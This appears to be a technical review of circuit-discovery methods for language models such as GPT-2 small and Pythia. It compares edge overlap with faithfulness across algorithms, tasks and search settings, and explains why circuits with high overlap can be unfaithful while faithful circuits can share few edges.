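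In the subject-verb agreement task, the model is given a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and must continue it with a verb that agrees with "keys". The corrupted prompt has "key" instead. The metric is the total probability of verbs with the right number minus the total probability of verbs with the wrong number. GPT-2 small averages 0.16 on the clean prompts and −0.16 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0 therefore gives more probability to the wrong verbs, as the full model does when given the corrupted prompt.

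The study has no hand-found reference circuit for this task, so Hanna and colleagues used the activation-patching circuit for comparison. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with it more than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges. But EAP's circuit was very unfaithful, while the EAP-IG and activation-patching circuits did well on faithfulness.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the failure largely to one missing edge, from the input embeddings to MLP 0. All the other methods gave that edge a high score.

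This edge matters so much because of its position in GPT-2 small. MLP 0 has only 13 incoming edges, one from the embeddings and 12 from the heads in its own layer. Its output can go to 408 places: the three inputs of each of the 132 later heads, the 11 later MLPs and the logits. If the circuit lacks the edge from the embeddings, MLP 0 receives the embedding of "key" instead of "keys" and passes a signal computed largely from the wrong word to every later component that reads its output. An edge-overlap score still counts this as one missing edge.

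EAP probably missed the edge because it relies on a single gradient. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. This did worse than EAP-IG on subject-verb agreement but about as well on the other five tasks. So adding a second gradient removes much of EAP's disadvantage, though subject-verb agreement also benefits from gradients at points between the two prompts.

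Edge rankings show the same conflict between overall similarity and faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges by their activation-patching scores and compared this ranking with those from two faster methods, EAP and EAP-IG. EAP's ranking was closer over the full list, and EAP-IG's was generally closer only among the top 50 or so edges. EAP-IG still produced more faithful circuits, because most of GPT-2 small's edges hardly affect any given task and their order matters little.

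### How one edge can cut every path

When a search misses one edge of a ten-edge chain, no clean signal reaches the logits and faithfulness is 0, even though the circuit has the other nine edges and all nine nodes. If the missing edge runs from the fourth node to the fifth, for example, the fifth node receives the corrupted value and passes it on.

Suppose instead that the ten edges form five separate routes, each with one head that reads the input and writes a fifth of the logit difference directly to the logits. Losing any one edge disables one head, and the other four still supply 0.8 of the logit difference. Recall is 0.9 in both cases, but faithfulness is 0 for the chain and 0.8 for the separate routes.

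If a search finds each edge independently with probability 0.9, the chain, which needs all ten edges, works with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Each of the five heads needs only two edges, so it works with probability 0.9², or 0.81. Average faithfulness is therefore about 0.35 for the chain and 0.81 for the five heads, although average recall is 0.9 for both. Real circuits mix the two arrangements. In subject-verb agreement, the edge into MLP 0 works like a link in a chain because many routes pass through it.

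#### Pruning

Before testing a circuit, Hanna and colleagues remove every node that has no incoming edge or no outgoing edge within the circuit, along with any edges still attached to it. They repeat this until no such nodes remain. In the broken chain, the fifth node has no incoming edge, so pruning removes it. That leaves the sixth node without an incoming edge, and so on to the end of the chain. The fourth node has no outgoing edge, so pruning also removes the first half, working backward from that node.

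Pruning doesn't change faithfulness. A node whose inputs are all corrupted produces its corrupted output whether or not it belongs to the circuit, and a node that sends nothing onward can't affect the answer. But pruning can greatly change overlap. In the broken chain, it lowers the Jaccard similarity with the reference from 0.9 to 0.

In this example, then, the two scores disagree only if we measure overlap before pruning. Hanna and colleagues measured precision and recall against the hand-found circuits before pruning, to follow the procedure of Syed and colleagues. Matching edges then count toward overlap even if they are on paths that lead nowhere.

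On subject-verb agreement, pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. These edges were all on routes to the logits, but none of the routes began at the input, because the circuits included no edges from the embeddings. EAP's circuit of 1,000 edges shrank to 807, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

#### Building a circuit from edge scores

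How researchers turn edge scores into a circuit also affects whether its paths are complete. Hanna and colleagues found that their greedy search, which builds the circuit outward from the logits, gave more faithful circuits than keeping the top-scoring edges.

The difference is easy to see in a small graph with two routes. One runs from the input to A, then to B, then to the logits. The other runs from C to D, then to the logits. Suppose the edges have these scores:

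| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| B → logits | 6 |
| input → A | 5 |
| C → D | 4 |
| A → B | 3 |
| D → logits | 1 |

If we keep the top three edges, we get B → logits, input → A and C → D, which don't connect to one another, so pruning removes them all. The greedy search starts with B → logits, then adds A → B rather than D → logits, and finally adds input → A. These three edges form a complete path from input to logits.

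The greedy search can still miss the only path that works if a single edge is badly underestimated. If the score of A → B were 0.5 instead of 3, the search would choose D → logits as its second edge and C → D as its third. Every node would then have a route to the logits, but none would receive anything from the input. The same thing happened to EAP's small circuits on subject-verb agreement.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to solve this problem with integer linear programming, a method that finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. Their program chooses the set of edges with the highest total score within a size limit. Every selected node except the input must have an incoming edge, and every one except the logits must have an outgoing edge. Because edges only run forward, every selected node lies on a complete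 path from the input to the logits.

Requiring complete paths did not consistently improve faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues tested the program with EAP-IG scores on six combinations of model and task. Compared with the greedy search, it brought faithfulness closer to 1 on three and moved it further away on the other three. The program was much better than the greedy search at maximizing the total score, so they suspect that the scores are not accurate enough. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with nonzero average scores changed sign when the researchers recomputed the scores on ten samples of the data.

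The choice between keeping the top-scoring edges and using greedy search may also matter less than it did in 2024. Mueller and colleagues warn that keeping the top edges often leaves no complete path, but they do so for most of their benchmark. They needed greedy search for good performance with only one scoring method, information flow routes. If a scoring method gives the crucial edges high scores, keeping the top edges will include them.

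### Larger models

Hanna and colleagues repeated the faithfulness comparison on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Where they could see a difference, EAP-IG again gave more faithful circuits than EAP. Hypernymy was again especially difficult. The complete failure on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small seemed to have disappeared, but they didn't test very small circuits, where it had been worst.

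These experiments were more limited than the originals, using 100 examples per task and leaving out activation patching because of the compute it requires. They confirm that EAP-IG's advantage carries over to larger models. But neither model had a reference circuit to compare with, so the experiments don't show that high overlap goes with low faithfulness in larger models.

### Six algorithms on IOI

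The full CircuitKIT comparison on IOI covers six algorithms in GPT-2 small. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues used 256 examples for discovery and 256 for evaluation in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They measured the overlap between each algorithm's top 15 nodes and 15 reference heads. They also measured faithfulness twice, once replacing activations outside the circuit with corrupted values and once setting them to zero.

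Three of the algorithms are EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the model instead of following a straight line. IBCircuit is Bian and colleagues' noise-based method. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model.

| Algorithm | Reference heads in the top 15 | Jaccard similarity | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros |
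|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 9 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With corrupted values, overlap and faithfulness mostly agree. The three algorithms that found the most reference heads all have a faithfulness score of 1.00, and among the others only CD-T departs from the overlap ranking. With zeros, the agreement largely disappears.

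EAP-GP has the best overlap, but it is a weak example of a circuit that matches the reference and is unfaithful, because it fails only with zeros, which can break a model for reasons unrelated to the task. Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on IOI in six models from different families. Faithfulness ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 with corrupted values and from 0.24 to 1.00 with zeros.

The overlap column also covers only the top 15 nodes, while the faithfulness scores are for much larger circuits. In another experiment at the same setting, the circuits kept 70% of the model's nodes, which in GPT-2 small would be about 109 of 156. A circuit that large doesn't need to be very selective to score well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuit scored only 2.1 times as high as random circuits of the same size.

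CD-T's score of zero overlap is also less striking given that 12 of its top 15 nodes were MLPs, which left at most three that could match reference heads. Its full circuit has 109 nodes, and GPT-2 small has only 12 MLPs, so the circuit must contain at least 97 of the model's 144 heads. A random choice of 97 heads would include about ten of the 15 reference heads, so the full circuit may contain many of the reference heads missing from its top 15.

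## How well does overlap predict faithfulness across tasks?

Researchers also use overlap to compare circuits for different tasks. If two circuits share many components, the model may do both tasks in the same way. If it does, each circuit should also be able to do the other's task. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts this.

### Swapping circuits between nine tasks

Hanna and colleagues needed some pairs of tasks in which each task's circuit would also work on the other task, because otherwise there would have been no cross-task faithfulness for overlap to predict. They therefore added three tasks to the six they had already studied in GPT-2 small. Two are versions of Greater-Than, one about price ranges and the other about number sequences. The third, Country-Capital, reverses Capital-Country.

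For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other eight tasks. They kept only the circuit's list of edges and used the new task's prompts and metric. They then divided each result by the faithfulness of the new task's own circuit, so a score of 1 means the transferred circuit is as faithful as the new task's own.

| Pair of tasks | Node Jaccard | Edge Jaccard | Cross-task faithfulness |
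|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Greater-Than | 0.6 or more | about 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Capital-Country and Country-Capital | 0.6 or more | about 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Hypernymy and Capital-Country | 0.58 | Much lower than for the pairs above | 0.61 for the Hypernymy circuit on Capital-Country, 0.2 the other way |
| Most other pairs | 0.25 or more | Often 0.05 to 0.15 | Near zero |

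### A strong correlation from easy cases

Cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. In linear fits, node overlap alone explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness, and edge overlap alone explained 70%. Using both still explained 74%, so adding edge overlap to node overlap barely improved the prediction.

These are strong fits, but Hanna and colleagues still advise against using overlap to predict faithfulness, because the prediction fails when overlap is moderate. The experiment has few such cases. It tests nine circuits on eight other tasks each, giving 72 results. Eight of these come from pairs of nearly identical tasks, and most of the rest are near zero.

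Data like this can produce a high correlation even if overlap doesn't predict faithfulness within either group. Suppose faithfulness averages 0.9 for the eight results on similar tasks and 0.05 for the other 64, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A score that only distinguished the two groups would have a correlation of 0.94 with faithfulness. Such a score would add little, because a researcher can already see that two versions of Greater-Than are similar.

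*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar problem when it pooled results from five Pythia models. It compared 80 pairs of measures, each with one measure of circuit structure and one of function. In 47 pairs, a correlation across all the models disappeared or reversed within individual models.

Overlap therefore seems good enough to separate nearly identical tasks from unrelated ones. The 2024 correlations provide much less information about the pairs in between, where a prediction would be most useful.

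### One overlap score for two directions

Hypernymy and Capital-Country show why moderate overlap is hard to interpret. Their Jaccard similarity is the same whichever circuit comes first, so any formula based on it predicts the same faithfulness in both directions. The actual values are 0.61 and 0.2, so the best single prediction, about 0.4, is off by about 0.2 each way, and more data would not reduce that error. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have only slightly higher node overlap, 0.64, but their circuits work well on each other's tasks.

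Circuit size probably explains much of the difference. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, and it also does moderately well on subject-verb agreement and Gender-Bias. Suppose one circuit has 200 edges and another consists of 50 of those edges. The larger circuit contains all of the smaller one's edges, but the smaller circuit lacks 150 of the larger one's. Their Jaccard similarity is only 50 / 200 = 0.25, because it can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's.

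Recall does depend on direction. In this example, the larger circuit recalls all of the smaller one, while the smaller recalls a quarter of the larger. When Hanna and colleagues used recall instead of Jaccard similarity, it correctly showed that the Hypernymy circuit covers many others. But it also introduced new errors, such as overestimating the similarity between Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks.

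One problem is that larger circuits tend to have higher recall, even when the extra edges are irrelevant. A random half of the model's edges would contain about half of any circuit's edges. Recall also counts every edge equally, as Jaccard similarity does.

Size can't be the only reason that one circuit works on another's task variant but not the reverse, because this also happens with circuits of equal size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* swapped equal-sized circuits between variants of the same task. In 86 of 136 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's variant. The median Jaccard similarity of these pairs was 0.55, against 0.54 for the 43 pairs in which both worked. Recall could not have predicted which circuit would work, since two circuits of equal size always have the same recall of each other.

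### Circuit swaps in larger models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used both scores to study whether language models process language separately from reasoning and other kinds of thought, as the human brain seems to. They compared five "formal" tasks, which test grammar and word meaning, with five "functional" tasks, which test abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and every circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on its own task.

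| Pair of tasks | Median edge Jaccard | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

When the researchers grouped tasks by their pattern of overlap, formal and functional tasks ended up mixed together. Grouping them by cross-task faithfulness put all five formal tasks in one cluster, with no functional tasks among them. Three functional tasks that require keeping track of people or objects, including IOI, had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.27, well above the median, but this group was much less clear in the faithfulness results.

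The faithfulness result is still weak evidence of shared mechanisms. A median of 0.11 means a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of another formal task's performance. The division was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with circuits of nodes or neurons.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) ran similar swaps between language and arithmetic tasks in five models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Overlap and faithfulness both broadly indicated that the circuits were separate, though faithfulness showed the differences between tasks more clearly. The researchers add that a few influential edges may support several tasks, so low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are independent.

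Their results also show that cross-task faithfulness depends on circuit size. One task was to spell out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating the answer. When every circuit had 2.5% of the model's edges, Llama's spelling circuit could also do arithmetic reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that spelling needs fewer edges and that the extra ones helped with arithmetic. The effect weakened when they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

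Fixing the circuit size creates another problem, because a task's own circuit may then score poorly. Cross-task faithfulness divides the borrowed circuit's score by that of the task's own circuit, so a borrowed circuit that scores 0.27 gets 0.9 if the task's own circuit scores only 0.3. Kisako and colleagues therefore also report the undivided scores.

### What a significant overlap shows

Even a small overlap can be far larger than chance would produce. To test for this, Hanna and colleagues compared each overlap with what two random circuits of the same sizes would share. Suppose the model has N edges and the two circuits have n and K of them. If someone picked the n edges at random, the probability that exactly k of them would belong to the other circuit is

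P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the probability of sharing at least as many edges as the real circuits do, so it is the sum of P(k) over that number and every larger one.

Two 300-edge circuits in GPT-2 small with a Jaccard similarity of 0.05 share about 29 edges. Random circuits of that size would share about three, and the probability that they would share 29 is less than one in 10¹⁸. Yet cross-task faithfulness was near zero for most pairs of tasks with edge overlap this low. In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues likewise found that nearly all the overlaps were statistically significant, although the median Jaccard similarity was 0.11.

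A significant result only rules out that the two circuits are independent random samples of edges. Independence was already unlikely, because a search looks for edges that affect the output, and some components affect it on almost every task. In the 2025 study, every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, and most of the edges common to all the circuits ran from one MLP to another. Excluding this shared network lowered the median Jaccard similarity only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the circuits also shared other edges.

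A stricter test would compare real circuits with random ones that favour the same parts of the model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) did this for individual weights. Its random sets included more weights from matrices with higher total importance scores. But neither the real sets of ten weights nor the random ones overlapped, so the result doesn't show how much a stricter baseline would matter for circuits that do overlap.

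Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits overlap heavily even when their tasks are unrelated, such as addition and school science questions. They used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

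Overlap did predict the effect of removing a circuit here, since circuits made of the same components did similar damage when removed. But Li and Subramani argue that those components may simply be necessary for every task. They therefore question earlier studies that treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In one of these studies, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium.

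The search method can affect overlap more than the task does. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with both EAP-IG and another method. The two methods' circuits for a given task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, less than half the similarity between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

Comparing node overlap with edge overlap can also mislead. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined language models that grade text and found much higher node overlap than edge overlap between tasks in Gemma-3-12B. The paper concludes that the tasks use the same components but connect them in partly different ways. This may be right, but random circuits would show a similar gap.

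### Weighting edges by importance

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues suggested replacing plain overlap with a weighted graph edit distance, which would count a difference in an important edge more heavily than one in a minor edge. Other researchers could calculate this distance only if published circuits included a score for every edge, so Hanna and colleagues encouraged authors to report these scores.

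In pilot experiments for the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues compared tasks by their edge scores, using two measures. For the first, they rescaled each task's scores to a common range and added up the differences between the two tasks' scores for each edge. The second was cosine similarity, which treats each task's scores as one long vector and compares the directions of the two vectors. Each measure gave nearly the same value for every pair of circuits, so neither could distinguish similar tasks from dissimilar ones. Hanna and colleagues think the edge scores probably caused this, since EAP and EAP-IG are better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of each edge's effect.

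They also proposed a weighted form of recall. Suppose a task's circuit has five edges, one with a score of 6 and four with a score of 1. A circuit missing only the first edge has an ordinary recall of 0.8 but a weighted recall of 0.4. Nobody seems to have published a full test of either measure. GPT-2 small would be a good place to start because Hanna and colleagues have already measured its edge effects on six tasks by activation patching, so the test would not have to rely on estimates.

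For now, Hanna and colleagues recommend cross-task faithfulness, which already accounts for importance because adding an important edge should raise the score more than adding a minor one. They acknowledge that a circuit from another task might also score well because it leaves out components that suppress the right answer.

Even with accurate edge scores, weighted overlap would not be equivalent to faithfulness. In the earlier example of a ten-edge chain, all the edges matter equally, so weighting would leave the broken chain's recall at 0.9, although its faithfulness is 0. *Tracking network dynamics* (2018), a survey of methods for comparing networks, describes Koutra and colleagues' proposal that a good similarity score should penalize a change more heavily if it disconnects part of the network. This criterion would address the problem.

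## Can a circuit be faithful and share few edges with the reference?

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and share no edges with the reference. In a toy model with two separate chains, like the earlier example, heads A and B both read the input and write to the output. Each head writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. The full model scores 1, and so does a circuit with only the path through A or only the path through B. If one of these circuits is the reference, the other has a faithfulness of 1 but shares no edges with it.

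If the reference contains both paths, either circuit has a precision of 1.0, and its recall and Jaccard similarity are 0.5.

Without the maximum in this example, the full model would score 2 and each path 1, so either circuit would have a faithfulness of only 0.5. The choice of metric can have the same effect as a maximum. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference on IOI. Either head alone puts "Mary" ahead of "John", so either circuit has 100% accuracy, although it produces only half the model's logit difference. Measuring faithfulness by accuracy will therefore tend to yield more pairs of faithful circuits with low overlap.

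Low overlap between two faithful circuits doesn't prove that the model has two separate paths. The search may be noisy and keep different minor edges each time, or the two searches may have used different prompts or different computational graphs.

### Which edges a search can detect

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, each made up of a node and the edges that lead into it. To illustrate the three types, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads that always write a fixed number, and varied the function that combines their outputs. The table shows the resulting output.

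| Gate | Both heads active | One head removed | Both heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The toy model with heads A and B is an OR gate. Noising, a search that starts from the clean run and corrupts one edge at a time, can't detect this gate because the other edge keeps the output at 1. It does detect AND and ADDER gates. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. It detects OR gates, because restoring one edge raises the output from 0 to 1, but it misses AND gates, which need both edges.

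Most circuit searches use noising, and they handle OR gates in different ways. ACDC keeps only the edge it tests last. Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over all the edges by gradient descent, also keeps one edge, and the mask's starting values determine which. EAP keeps neither, because it estimates each edge's effect while the other is still active, when small changes to either edge don't change the output.

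The smallest circuits with perfect faithfulness therefore include every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge from each OR gate. A model with ten two-edge OR gates would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits.

Circuits that use different edges from the same OR gates can still overlap a lot. If each circuit has one edge from each of 10 two-edge OR gates and the same 20 edges from other gates, two circuits picked at random share about 25 of their 30 edges, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.71. Even if every edge came from a two-edge OR gate, two random circuits would share about half their edges, for a similarity of about 0.33. If repeated searches give a much lower average than that, the model must have more than two alternatives at many points, or something other than redundancy is reducing the overlap.

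Chen and colleagues looked for gates in GPT-2 small by running noising and denoising searches on IOI and matching the sizes of the resulting circuits. They classed edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. Then they removed one or two edges leading into the same node. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. This fits the theory, but the labels depend on matching the sizes well, because a much larger noising circuit will put some ADDER edges in the AND group.

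The OR gates nearly always joined heads that have the same role in the hand-found IOI circuit. For example, several induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, fed the same S-inhibition head, which steers later heads away from that name. The AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

This pattern could lower overlap with the reference even when a search works well. Conmy and colleagues turned the hand-found circuit into an edge list that links whole groups of heads, so a search that keeps only one edge from each OR gate would miss many of those links without losing faithfulness.

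If OR gates make searches unstable, a method that finds all their edges should give more consistent results. Chen and colleagues tested this by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the edges found in only one circuit of each pair. They did this for noising alone and for noising combined with denoising. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method lowered the average count by 89.6 edges with Edge Pruning, 21.8 with ACDC and 4.7 with EAP.

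The direction of the effect fits their explanation, but its size is hard to judge. Two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ by as many as 2,000 edges, and the published figures give the reduction in variation but not how much remained.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit, which rules out noise in the search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this with an MLP that computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections.

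They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on every validation example. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations.

The median number of interpretations across all circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, even though the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

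Larger networks have too many circuits to test them all, but part of a network may be small enough to test completely. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones and tested every circuit in its narrow last layers. They found 3,209 that worked. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many working circuits.

These results prove that more than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour, even with a fixed graph, fixed data and no search error. Those circuits may still have much in common, because the count included circuits that weren't minimal, and two that differed only by one idle connection counted as two. The networks were also far simpler than a language model.

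### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

The two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are the clearest case of low overlap in a real language model. The paper found the first by training a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small, and the second by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when all edges outside it were set to zero.

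The penalty accounts for only part of the difference. The researchers also ran the search 20 times without it, changing only the random starting values. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Together they used 6,560 different edges, each of which appeared in three of the 20 circuits on average.

The paper concludes that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for IOI, all active during normal operation. Its own ablation results suggest that the two circuits aren't independent in the way that paths A and B are in the toy model, where removing A leaves B working. When the researchers removed the 1,158-edge circuit from GPT-2 small, 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained, along with the rest of the model, but accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either some of the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or the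 second circuit works only when everything outside it is set to zero.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers looked at which edges recurred across circuits and found a three-edge circuit that reached 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to MLP 0, then to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), then to the output. Removing these three edges from the larger circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. However, when the researchers split IOI into two tasks by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each task that avoided all three edges.

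The three-edge circuit may also solve the task differently from the full model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head gets no query or key signal, so it should attend to all positions equally. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If so, the circuit finds the right name by counting, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how GPT-2 small normally does the task.

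### Noise in the search

Some of the variation between circuits comes from arbitrary details of the search. Within each layer, ACDC tests the heads in numerical order, although the numbers have no meaning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shuffled this order and kept the threshold fixed. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. They all shared 174 edges, so about half of a typical circuit didn't depend on the order.

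The training objective also affects how much circuits overlap. With Edge Pruning, the lowest Jaccard similarity between any two IOI circuits was 0.34 when the objective was to match the model's full output distribution, and 0.064 when it was only to favour the right name. Accuracy was 97% and 99%, respectively. Matching the full distribution is stricter, so fewer circuits should qualify, and random variation should have less effect on which one is found.

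The choice of prompts also adds noise to EAP and EAP-IG. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. EAP and EAP-IG average their scores over a limited number of prompts, so a different choice of prompts can easily move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

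The researchers resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, then ran EAP-IG on each. The IOI circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.67 and disagreed with the model on 11% of prompts. Newly generated prompts gave a higher similarity, 0.88, which is surprising because new prompts should vary at least as much as resampled ones. Disagreement with the model also fell to 3%, so the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

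They then kept the data fixed and changed the method. In the table, disagreement is the share of IOI prompts on which the circuit and GPT-2 small gave different answers.

| Method | Edges | Disagreement | Jaccard similarity with the EAP-IG circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 20 | 11% | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, ablating with the mean at each position | 21 | 14% | 0.78 |
| Gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts only | 19 | 11% | 0.70 |
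| EAP | 12 | 10% | 0.39 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | 5 | 10% | 0.04 |

The circuits perform about equally well, but their Jaccard similarity with the EAP-IG circuit ranges from 0.04 to 1.00. Size explains part of this range. The EAP-IG circuit has 20 edges, so a five-edge circuit can't have a similarity above 0.25 with it, though the five-edge circuit here shares only one edge. EAP's circuit looks quite different from EAP-IG's by this measure, but nine of its 12 edges are also in EAP-IG's.

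Such tiny circuits also probably can't do the whole task alone. On subject-verb agreement, the same study reports single-edge circuits that disagreed with GPT-2 small on only about 6% of prompts. Hanna and colleagues needed far larger circuits, so the test of the single-edge circuits may have been unusually lenient.

Méloux and colleagues found even lower overlaps in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but these don't show whether faithful circuits can share few edges. On IOI, the circuits' predictions differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts, and two unfaithful circuits can differ simply because both are wrong.

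### Different edges, one mechanism

Two circuits can also differ in many edges and still rely on the same core. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues this from its 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, and the model must predict the target next.

The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each on newly generated prompts. Differences between runs within a band show how noisy ACDC is, and any additional difference between bands can be attributed to word frequency.

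Most of the variation was noise. In the smallest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.80 within a band and 0.76 between bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, it was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.37 share about 54% of their edges.

Circuits from the same band still reached 99% to 102% of their original accuracy on each other's prompts. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits were not specialized for that band, since adding them to the common core helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

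In a further test that didn't depend on ACDC, the researchers took a model's internal state from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests could distinguish two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorized pair, with a cue indicating which method to use. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two methods used different components. Circuits for the same method had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different methods. Edges specific to one method did not help with the other.

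The Pythia circuits are therefore unlike the two paths in the toy model, because they differ mostly in edges that add little once the common core is present. Removing any one circuit also cut the model's accuracy to nearly zero, which would be unlikely if a complete second route existed. The paper leaves open whether Pythia has redundant pathways and says the way to find out would be to ablate several circuits together.

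It also compared ACDC's circuits with EAP-IG circuits of the same size and found similarities of 0.28 to 0.60. But in the four larger models, these EAP-IG circuits had an accuracy of 15% or less, so they are not a second set of faithful circuits.

### Different prompts and different graphs

Changing the words didn't seem to change the mechanism in Pythia, but changing a task's form sometimes does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* created 32 variants of four tasks by changing their syntax, complexity or subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with three people instead of two, and with letters instead of names.

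When the researchers swapped circuits between variants, neither circuit worked on the other's variant in seven of the 136 pairs. These seven pairs, four of them from IOI, are the study's best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. In GPT-2 small, at least one circuit failed on the other's variant in every one of the seven pairs of IOI variants. A circuit found on one kind of IOI prompt can therefore differ from a reference made with another kind, even if both are right for their own prompts.

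In another task, the model read which object was in which box and had to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for the first and eighth objects had a Jaccard similarity of 0.41, while circuits for objects in neighbouring positions had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76.

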